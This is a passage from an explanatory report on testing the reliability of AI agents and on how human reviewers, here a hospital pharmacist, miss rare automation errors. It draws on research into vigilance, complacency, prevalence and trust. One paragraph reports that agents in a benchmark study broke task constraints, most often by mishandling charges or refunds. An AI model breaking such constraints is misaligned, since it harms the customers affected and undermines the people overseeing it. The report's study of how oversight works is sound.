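The limit is less severe for more common events. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to bound their rate. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to about 16 months. The hospital's agent has a similar advantage, because the hospital can replay old orders much faster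 than its staff write new ones. But somebody still has to judge the answers, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than producing them.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reached much the same view when they looked back at their paper. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt was now about whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the marking of results. They also denied setting a fixed numerical limit, since the limit differs between systems. Industrial standards have not resolved the difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

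### Dependent trials and changing agents

Suppose the hospital gets its 30,000 trials by running 300 orders 100 times each. If the agent always gives the same result on the same order, the test contains only 300 independent pieces of evidence, and the upper bound is one in 100 instead of one in 10,000. For cases in between, survey statisticians use an approximate formula for the effective number of trials:

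$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. With ρ at 0.5, the 30,000 runs provide about as much information as 600 independent ones. A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because correlation can't be measured when every result is the same. It is safer to apply the rule of three to the number of distinct cases and use the repeat runs to measure how much the agent's results vary.

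Distinct cases can also fail together, for instance when many orders rely on the same outdated drug list. Field records often vary more than they would if events were independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* analyses 479 occasions on which test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts, adjusted for mileage and a steady trend, had about twice the variance that independent events would produce. Waymo's rate appeared to be falling slightly when events were assumed to be independent, but the trend was indistinguishable from zero after correcting for the extra variation.

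Changing the agent also weakens the bound, because the earlier tests were run on a different system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* calls for new tests of the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes. Even repairs require new tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault that makes the software worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures afterwards can restore confidence. A hospital that takes three months to check 30,000 orders will never finish testing its current agent if the provider replaces the model every two months.

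### Success on one try and on every try

Repeated runs can give two very different scores. The measure called pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$P(\text{at least one succeeds}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and gets four independent tries at each, it will succeed at least once on 99.99% of tasks and all four times on 66%. But if the agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, both scores are 90%. The gap between the two scores therefore shows how much of the failure is due to chance.

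Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can run every attempt through a good automatic test and keep one that passes. The hospital has no such test for picking the right order out of four and needs the agent to be right every time, so pass^k is the more relevant measure.

In November, Google DeepMind published a benchmark built around this distinction. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate the chance that a model would answer a question correctly four times out of four. To pass a family, a model must get all sixteen answers right, four for each question.

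The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they got at least one answer right in every family. When every answer in a family had to be right, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest. If its errors had been independent, its single-try score of 97.8% would have implied a family score of only about 70%. It did much better because it failed the same few questions nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

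When one of the top 12 models made any error in a family, its errors were usually confined to one of the four variants of the question, so a hospital that tested a single wording of each request could easily miss a problem. Models from different companies also tended to fail the same questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. This overlap is a reason to doubt that a second model can serve as an independent checker.

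These figures don't measure the error rate on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had failed it. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions had been collected, but the questions still test weaknesses that models tend to share. Refusals also count as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about four points, although a hospital might well prefer a refusal to a wrong order.

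Human raters, working without calculators, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of four raters solved. Each rater answered a question only once and saw no variants, so the study has no human score comparable to the 85.8%.

### Consistency and confidence in agents

*Humanity's First Exam* tests single answers without tools. Rabanser and colleagues ran repeated tests on agents that carry out many steps and divided reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way on repeated runs. Robustness is whether it copes with rewording, faulty tools and changed data formats. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often and how badly it breaks constraints.

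Their measure of outcome consistency uses the share of runs that succeed on each task, *p̂ₜ*, averaged over *T* tasks:

$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{p}_t\,(1-\hat{p}_t)$$

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five have the same result, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. An agent that failed every run would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

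The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 remaining airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random.

Overall reliability improved only a little over those two years, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. The newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation among agents was getting a charge or refund wrong.

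The evidence from Rabanser and colleagues is limited because they used only one software set-up for each benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest available. The samples are also small for estimating rare errors. Even if an agent completed all 26 tasks in a sample without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 11%.

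Their most important finding for human oversight comes from asking the agent, after each task, how confident it was in its result. An agent is well *calibrated* if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every success has a higher score than every failure. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

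A well-calibrated agent may still be unable to tell when to ask for help. If the hospital's agent reported 99.9% confidence in every order and got 99.9% of them right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not distinguish the ten harmful orders from the other 9,990. Sending low-confidence orders to a pharmacist works only if the agent is less confident about the orders it gets wrong, and the GAIA results give little reason to assume this on open-ended work. Rabanser and colleagues also asked the agent for its confidence only after it had finished. This is useful for a final check before an order is sent, but it does not show whether the agent would have stopped to ask before taking an irreversible step.

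## How well people detect rare failures

If the agent's stated confidence does not identify the ten harmful orders, the pharmacist has to find them by reviewing the orders. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, when radar and sonar operators tended to miss faint signals near the end of a watch. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory study published in 1948. For two hours, volunteers watched the single hand of a blank clock face move in small, equal steps and reported its occasional larger jumps. Detection fell by 10% to 15% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the remaining 90 minutes.

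This fall in detection with time on task is called the *vigilance decrement*. It usually becomes noticeable within about 15 minutes, and sooner if the task is demanding. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) cites experiments in which trained lifeguards became markedly worse at spotting drowning swimmers within ten minutes, however experienced they were. Detection also depends on how conspicuous the signal is. A radar operator at the end of a watch would be unlikely to miss a large flashing light but could easily miss a small dim one.

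False alarms usually fall along with detections, so sensitivity, *d′*, hardly changes, but watchers come to require more evidence before they report anything. Sensitivity tends to fall when events arrive quickly, at about 24 a minute or more, and watchers must compare each one with something they remember. A pharmacist who had to clear all 10,000 orders in an eight-hour shift would see about 21 a minute and would rely on memory for many of the dose limits.

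Watching a clock hand, as Mackworth's volunteers did, is very different from checking a medication order. *The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 review of 75 years of this research, acknowledges that much of it became unrealistic as psychologists turned to testing theories of why vigilance declines. Mackworth's volunteers also had no automation to rely on and no other tasks, whereas people who supervise automation usually have both.

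### Monitoring alongside other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, was constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine had changing reliability.

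The researchers called this *complacency*, meaning checking an automated system less often or less closely than the situation calls for. It disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, and some people in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor, so this experiment alone doesn't show that better automation makes people less careful.

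*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews several eye-tracking studies in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated task. Two research teams moved that display to the centre of the screen, and people still missed failures. This suggests that the manual tasks drew attention away from the automated one even when it was displayed centrally.

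Malfunctions were frequent in the 1993 experiment, but real automation may fail only once in months. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore tested whether people would notice a single failure. Those who had other tasks to do were more likely to miss it, particularly if it came late in the session. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants fly by hand over three sessions while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays, and recorded whether they detected one automation failure. In this study, higher reliability did lead to worse monitoring, as did more experience with the system and more mentally demanding displays.

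Bailey (2004) reports in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, the dissertation behind these experiments, that the demanding displays had one of the largest effects and that people kept getting worse at monitoring them as they gained experience. If pharmacists behave similarly, a trial in the agent's first week would overstate how many errors they would catch in its third month.

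### Near-perfect automation

In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes. It overlooked one target (an automation miss) and flagged one thing that was not a target (an automation false alarm). Only 34% of participants correctly identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm.

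The first figure represents about 25 people, so the 95% range from sampling error alone is roughly 24% to 46%. Each person also met only one mistake of each kind, so part of the gap could come from those particular incidents. But a plausible reason for the gap is that a false alarm puts something on the screen for a person to check and reject, while an automation miss is a silent error that a person finds only by searching material the automation has already passed as clear. For the pharmacist, a miss would be an order that should have carried an interaction warning and didn't.

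An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers found a similar gap (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019, *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*). Ninety-six people monitored displays whose automation was right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They overlooked automation misses about two and a half times as often as automation false alarms. They did worse overall when the workload was high, but a display's reliability made little difference to how many of its failures they caught.

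The experiment's design may explain why that flat result seems to contradict Bailey and Scerbo. Everyone monitored all three displays at once, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention fairly evenly. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people form one level of trust for the whole system. If so, the experiment shows that people do not adjust their checking display by display, but not what would happen if every display improved from 70% to 95%. Even the best display was wrong one time in 20, far more often than a single miss in 40 minutes. The hospital should not assume from this study that its pharmacist's catch rate will stay level as the agent improves.

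### The prevalence effect

Many of the failures in these experiments were brief, so a person could miss one by looking away at the wrong moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray of a suitcase stays on the screen until the screener moves on. A medication order also stays on the screen. When targets are rare, people miss more of them even in images that stay on the screen.

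People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Other psychologists have since found the effect in searches for letters, skin lesions and road hazards.

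The low-prevalence effect also occurs in trained people. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites experiments that found it in radiologists and in officers of the US Transportation Security Administration. The targets they look for at work are rarer than the 1% that Wolfe's volunteers saw. Screening finds three or four breast cancers in every 1,000 North American women, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the prevalence of targets in airport baggage well below 1%.

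*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The 95% figure doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because how often screeners miss a weapon also depends on how well it is hidden. Separating the two would require a matching test at higher prevalence.

### Why rarity raises misses

When failures are rare, people want more evidence before they report one, and they spend less time looking. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage screening, reports that when targets become rare, hits and false alarms usually both fall, and people decide sooner that nothing is there. They also look at fewer of the objects in each bag.

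The joint fall in hits and false alarms points to a higher threshold, *c*, rather than poorer sensitivity. Suppose Wolfe's volunteers raised a false alarm on 5% of harmless bags when half the bags held a target. (The 5% is only for illustration.) With 93% of targets detected, their *d′* would be about 3.1. If *d′* then stayed the same while detections fell to 70%, *c* would have risen by

$$\Phi^{-1}(0.93) - \Phi^{-1}(0.70) = 1.48 - 0.52 = 0.95$$

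and false alarms would have fallen to about 0.5%. If false alarms had stayed at 5% while detections fell, the cause would have been a loss of sensitivity instead.

An ideal observer would also raise the threshold. At 1% prevalence the odds against a target are 99 to 1, so if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold is

$$c^* = \frac{\ln 99}{d'} = \frac{4.6}{3.1} \approx 1.5$$

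With that threshold, the ideal observer would miss nearly half of all targets, more than Wolfe's volunteers did. A 30% miss rate could therefore come from people responding sensibly to the task as it appeared to them. It is dangerous because a missed bomb or overdose is far worse than a false alarm.

Stopping early causes misses that cannot be fixed by telling people to object more readily. Suppose an order has ten fields, an error is equally likely in any of them, and the pharmacist habitually approves after reading seven. She can catch at most 70% of errors, however good her judgement of the fields she reads, because she has no evidence about the other three. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, also describe faster "target absent" answers when targets are rare. In some tasks the cause may be partly physical.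 *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can fall into a habit of pressing the "no" button, and press it before they have finished looking.

### Tired, bored or busy elsewhere

Thresholds and early stopping describe what changes, but not why a person's attention declines over a session or moves away from the automation. Psychologists have offered many explanations, most of which belong to one of three families. *Exhausted attention* means that monitoring is hard mental work and uses up a limited resource. *Under-stimulation* means that monitoring is so dull that people respond automatically and their minds wander. The third explanation is that people make a *reasonable allocation of effort*, and spend less of it where they expect few errors. In their simplest forms, the explanations make different predictions:

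| Change to the task | Exhausted attention | Under-stimulation | Allocation of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the monitoring harder | Detection declines faster | Detection declines more slowly | Depends on the rewards |
| Remove the person's other tasks | Little change, or some improvement | Detection gets worse | Detection improves |
| Make a missed failure more costly | Little lasting change | Some improvement | People check more often |

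Experiments that made monitoring harder favour exhaustion as the explanation for declining vigilance. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, cites several in which greater demands led to a steeper decline, and reports that lack of sleep seems to make it worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) reports similar results for tasks that load working memory. But Sharpe and Tyndall point out that the decline begins very quickly and that a short break can largely reverse it, which would be odd if people had used up something that takes time to replace.

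The main evidence for under-stimulation comes from asking people what they are thinking about. According to the editorial *Advances in vigilance research* (2026), Schwartzman and colleagues found that stray thoughts became more frequent as performance declined, even over short periods. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) describe a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they did not have to interact with the system. Gouraud and colleagues suggested that complacency might be the link, because a person who trusts the automation can spare attention for other thoughts.

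The same researchers then tested the idea in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), and the result went against it. Sixteen volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong side 27 times out of 67 in one session and only five times in the other. About every two minutes, the volunteers answered a question on a second screen about where their attention had been.

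The share of answers reporting thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. The autopilot's reliability had no detectable effect on mind wandering, although the volunteers clearly noticed the difference, rating their trust in the better autopilot 3.8 out of 5 and the worse one 2.9. Mind wandering seems to have depended on how long they had been doing the task rather than how much they trusted the autopilot.

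The volunteers caught most errors in both sessions, about 87% of the 27 in one and 92% of the five in the other. (The paper's text swaps these figures, reporting 23 detected errors for the session that had only five.) An orange circle appeared around any obstacle that the drone was about to hit, which made the errors hard to overlook. The researchers never asked about attention during an error, so the experiment could not show whether wandering thoughts cause misses. It was also small, its volunteers were beginners, and an autopilot that fails one time in 14 is not very reliable. The researchers suggest that complacency may need longer to develop.

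*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment from the same laboratory, separated the effects of waiting from those of tiredness. Twelve people supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of its changes followed a rule. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. People responded more slowly after longer waits, and their eyes behaved differently after a long wait than they did late in the session, which suggests at least two separate processes. The analysis left out the roughly 10% of trials in which people gave no response, so it measures slowness rather than misses.

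The best evidence for the allocation-of-effort explanation is still the 1993 finding that people monitored very efficiently when they had nothing else to do. The under-stimulation explanation predicts the opposite, at least over a 30-minute session. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, draws on a wider set of studies and also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Motivation matters in visual search too, since raising it reduced the prevalence effect in the 2025 study that recounts Wolfe's result.

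However, allocation doesn't easily explain Mackworth's clock results, because his volunteers had no other task to favour and still got worse. One reply, from the opportunity-cost model in psychology, is that people always have something else to think about, and the mind keeps weighing it against the current task. This may well be true, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because any lapse then counts as a choice. Allocation is the best-supported of the three explanations for a pharmacist who answers the phone and advises nurses while orders scroll past. If she only watched the orders for two hours, exhaustion and boredom would probably matter more.

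### When low checking is complacent

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that it may be unfair to call people complacent if they allocate their effort sensibly. A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even someone with a perfect schedule will miss some failures. In their view, people are complacent only if they check less often than is optimal. Merritt and colleagues make the related argument that if researchers infer complacency only from a missed error, they cannot then use complacency to explain the miss.

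The optimal rate is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a person looks at the automation every *T* seconds, and each look costs *c* seconds of other work. Failures begin at a rate of λ per second and continue until the person notices them, and each second of delay does as much harm as losing *k* seconds of work. On average, a failure starts halfway between two looks and lasts *T*/2 seconds. The total cost per second, and the interval that minimises it, are

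$$\text{cost} = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda k T}{2}, \qquad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda k}}$$

If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. Suppose each check takes two seconds, and each second of delay in noticing a failure does twice as much harm as a second of lost work. If a failure occurs every ten minutes, the person should check about every 35 seconds. If one occurs every 1,000 minutes, the best interval is nearly six minutes. If an experimenter allows one minute to report a failure, someone checking every 35 seconds would catch every failure, while someone checking every six minutes would catch only about 17%, even though both are using the best interval.

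A count of missed failures therefore cannot show that people are complacent. Experimenters could test for complacency by telling participants how often the automation fails, paying them for the manual task and fining them for every second that a failure goes unnoticed. They could then calculate the best interval between checks of the automation and measure the actual interval with an eye tracker. Participants who checked less often than the calculated best would be complacent, while those who checked on time but did not see the failure would have a different problem, closer to the lapses studied in vigilance research. As a further test, experimenters could raise the fine, since participants who were allocating their effort sensibly would then check more often.

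Real reviewers seldom have the numbers this calculation needs. A pharmacist who has seen 1,000 good orders in a row cannot tell from them whether the agent makes one harmful error in 1,000 or one in a million, and the best checking rates for the two are very different. The best rate also depends on whose interests *k* reflects, because a checking schedule that suits the pressures on the pharmacist may still let through far too many errors for the hospital.

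### What is firm, and what varies

The prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement are the firmest findings here. Psychologists have replicated both in many tasks, with professionals as well as students. The evidence that people monitor automation less closely when they have other work is also strong. How much a person misses is far less settled. Sibley's participants caught 34% of silent automation misses, and Wolfe's volunteers caught 70% of targets at 1% prevalence. Gouraud's participants caught 92% of errors, but there were only a handful, and they came with a visible warning. None of these people were reading medication orders, and none faced errors as rare as one in 1,000, so the hospital cannot use any of these figures as its pharmacist's catch rate.

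Much of the variation in detection rates comes from the task. Failures with obvious signs are easier to catch than silent ones, and comparing two things side by side is easier than comparing one with a memory of the other. Extra tasks reduced detection in the experiments by Parasuraman and by Foroughi, but after an hour of monitoring, people may do better if they have something else to do.

People also differ a good deal in how well they monitor. Someone who is good at one monitoring task tends to stay good at it but may do poorly at another, so a general test of attention is a weak guide to who should review orders. Training and experience help in some tasks, including airport screening, where skilled people sometimes show little or no decline over time. But Sharpe and Tyndall note that elite soldiers, who can stay vigilant for longer than most people, still have measurable lapses, and Merritt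 and colleagues report complacency among experts as well as beginners.

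## Trust in reliable automation and readiness to take over

How closely the pharmacist checks an order depends partly on how much she trusts the agent. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. The pharmacist's trust is *calibrated* if it matches what the agent can do. She uses the agent where it fails if she trusts it too much, and turns down good help if she trusts it too little.

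Lee and See also use two terms to describe how finely trust follows capability. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. If the pharmacist feels equally comfortable with an agent that errs once in 100 orders and one that errs once in 10,000, her trust has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time, such as children's doses rather than all doses, or this week's version of the agent rather than last month's.

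### Trust, reliance and attention

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so the pharmacist can rely on the agent while distrusting it. On a night shift with 400 orders waiting, she may approve doses that she would rather have worked out herself. Lee and See list workload, time limits and the effort of switching between automatic and manual control among the reasons reliance can differ from trust. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In one study they cite, a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence of trust, since a pharmacist who trusts the agent and one who has no time to question its doses would both approve nearly everything.

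Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 people do a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of warning signals that were right 70% of the time. Over three sessions, people came to trust the signals' performance more and looked at the monitoring task less. Sato and colleagues suggest that experience can help people calibrate their trust. That is possible, but a rise in trust improves calibration only if trust was too low at first, and signals that are wrong 30% of the time still leave many errors to catch.

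Lee and See describe how trust in automation can reinforce itself. People monitor automation less often when they trust it, so they see fewer of its faults and trust it even more. Silent errors make this worse because the pharmacist can notice them only by monitoring.

### A good average with a bad exception

Some drugs, such as methotrexate for arthritis, are normally taken weekly rather than daily. Suppose one order in 1,000 is for a weekly drug, and the agent writes half of these as daily doses. It makes one harmful error in every 2,000 other orders. A day's 10,000 orders would then include ten for weekly drugs, five of them wrong, and about five harmful errors among the other 9,990. The overall rate of harmful errors would still be one in 1,000.

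A pharmacist who has seen 1,000 correct orders in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. But there is about a 60% chance that none of the 1,000 was for a weekly drug, in which case she has learned nothing about the agent's weakness with those drugs. Her trust can be almost perfectly calibrated on average but badly wrong for the ten weekly-drug orders each day. If she knew about this weakness, she could check those ten orders carefully and have a chance to catch half of the day's harmful errors.

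People's trust can be this specific in some settings. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But Foroughi's participants seemed to form one level of trust for a whole set of displays. The hospital's agent is probably closer to Foroughi's case, because it handles every drug through the same screen and in the same fluent style. The hospital would do better to tell pharmacists which types of order the agent gets wrong than to hope they work it out.

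### After the first visible error

Many people expect automation to be perfect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, link this expectation to a tendency to underestimate a system's reliability after seeing it make mistakes. They cite an experiment in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that an aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, when the true figure was 75%. People who were told 60% or 75% underestimated the aid's reliability, and those who were told 90% estimated it more accurately. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, adds that the stated figure did not affect how often people followed the aid, even though it affected how reliable they thought the aid was.

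How much should one error change the pharmacist's mind? A simple benchmark for someone who starts with no opinion puts the chance that the next order is wrong at

$$\frac{\text{errors seen} + 1}{\text{orders seen} + 2}$$

After 1,000 correct orders, a reviewer's estimate of the agent's error rate should be about one in 1,000. If the next order is wrong, her estimate should double to about one in 500, but that hardly justifies reworking every order by hand. The type of error matters more than the count. If the agent wrongly orders methotrexate daily, she has strong reason to doubt its next methotrexate order but only weak reason to doubt its next paracetamol order.

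Real trust moves more slowly and less neatly. Lee and See report that it falls over a period after a fault and also takes time to return. A simple model of the recovery is

$$D(t) = D_0\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where *D*₀ is the initial loss of trust, *D*(*t*) is the part still missing after time *t*, and τ sets the speed of recovery. A time-series model built on this kind of gradual change explained between 60% and 86% of the variation in operators' reliance in one set of data. If τ were two weeks, 37% of the loss would remain after two weeks and 14% after four. A pharmacist whose hospital updates the agent every month would then always be carrying some distrust, or some confidence, that belongs to an earlier version.

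Lost trust may never fully recover. Lee and See suggest that one reason is that a person who has gone back to working by hand no longer sees the automation succeed. They also report that a small fault with unpredictable results can damage trust more than a large, constant one. They found that people will use faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance.

The evidence is less clear on whether early reliability protects trust. In an experiment that Schuler describes, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) switched the reliability of a ship-classification aid between 55% and 95%. People's use of the aid fell more when reliability dropped than it rose when reliability improved. But Lee and See cite earlier work in which trust was more resilient when reliability started high and then declined. One experiment measured use and the other trust, which may explain the difference. Even at its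 most reliable, Hutchinson's aid was wrong one time in 20, so neither pattern necessarily holds for a pharmacist who first sees the automation make an error after months.

### Missed problems and false alarms

When a hospital adds an automated check that flags doubtful orders, the pharmacist develops one habit for flagged orders and another for the rest. Researchers call acting on an alarm *compliance*. They often use *reliance* in a narrower sense, to mean taking no action when the alarm is silent. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM* (Yamani, 2025) gives the example of a smoke detector. People comply with it when they leave the building because it sounds, and rely on it when they stay because it doesn't.

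In Yamani's experiment, false alarms reduced compliance more than misses did, and misses reduced reliance more than false alarms did. Both kinds of error lowered trust by about the same amount, so a hospital that only asked its pharmacists how much they trusted an automated order check would not learn whether they were ignoring its flags or rechecking orders it had passed.

False alarms can do broader damage than missed failures. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some had no aid, and some had a perfect alarm. Two other groups had alarms that were right in 48 of 80 trials. One alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told each group which kind of error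 to expect.

Sensitivity (*d′*) was 3.0 with no aid, 2.6 with the alarm that missed failures and 2.0 with the alarm that gave false warnings. People who got false warnings also steered worse than those with a perfect alarm, even while their own alarm was silent, which suggests that they had stopped relying on its silence as well as its warnings. People whose alarm missed failures reported about 95% of them, far above the 34% in Sibley's experiment, but Dixon's students knew that misses were coming, and misses occurred in two of every five trials. Each group had only about eight people. Yamani concedes that error rates of around 30%, common in this research, are unrealistically high.

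Schuler's meta-analysis distinguishes the share of alarms that are correct from the share of silences that are. As either share rose, people followed the system more often without checking. Failures to sound an alarm seemed to affect checking more than false alarms did, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

These two habits can combine badly when errors are rare. Suppose the hospital's check flags 200 orders a day, including five of the ten harmful ones. Because the other 195 flags are false, the pharmacist learns to dismiss flags. She also learns not to check the 9,800 orders without a flag, since 9,795 of them are fine. Together, these habits could let nearly all ten harmful orders through.

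Giving people a way to verify alarms helps them respond selectively. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), which Schuler describes, people running a simulated chemical plant often followed nearly every alarm or ignored nearly every one when they could not check whether an alarm was true. Far fewer did so when they had access to the underlying information, except when the alarms were least accurate.

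### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) concluded that an aid right less than about 70% of the time is likely to make people perform worse than they would alone. The figure came from 35 comparisons in 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid, according to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a straight line relating the score to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

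Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with a partly different set of 12 studies and used the size of each effect. Their line was

$$d = 7.11\,r - 4.64$$

where *r* is reliability and *d* is the benefit of the aid in standard deviations. It crosses zero at 65%, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies showed any harm, and both came from one research group using similar simulated flying tasks. Without them, there would be no crossing point to estimate.

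Results also vary too much for a single reliability percentage to determine whether an aid helps or hurts performance. In the published version of Dixon's experiment, two aids were each right 60% of the time. The one that raised false alarms lowered performance by more than two standard deviations, while the effects of the one that missed failures ranged from a loss of 1.0 standard deviation to a gain of 0.4. In a visual search task from another laboratory, an aid that was right only 67% of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations.

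Poor aids are still a reasonable concern because, as Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect…*, people may keep depending on a weak aid when they would do better to ignore it. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, students sorting shapes into two categories were slower with an aid that performed at chance, right half the time, than with no aid.

For rare errors, however, the 70% rule is almost useless. An alarm that never sounded would classify about 99.9% of the hospital's orders correctly, and the check with 195 false alarms a day would classify about 98% correctly. Rein and colleagues encountered this problem when they assessed software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Its score was above their confidence interval when they counted many aircraft pairs that it had correctly ignored, and below the interval when they counted none.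 The hospital should instead measure what share of harmful orders the check flags and what share of its flags are correct.

### Showing how the aid reached its advice

One way to help people judge when to trust an aid is to show them its reasoning. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this with 193 people, who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated aid recommended a vehicle each time. Its information and advice were fully correct in 65% of missions for some people and 90% for others.

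Everyone saw the aid's scores for the two vehicles. Half also saw how it had calculated them, including which hazards it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. A map on the same screen showed the hazards, so people could spot any that the aid had left out or miscalculated.

People with the less reliable aid were worse at accepting good advice and judging the information behind it than people with the 90% aid, but showing them the calculation eliminated this gap. Showing the calculation also reduced the average time to a correct decision from 18 seconds to 13.5.

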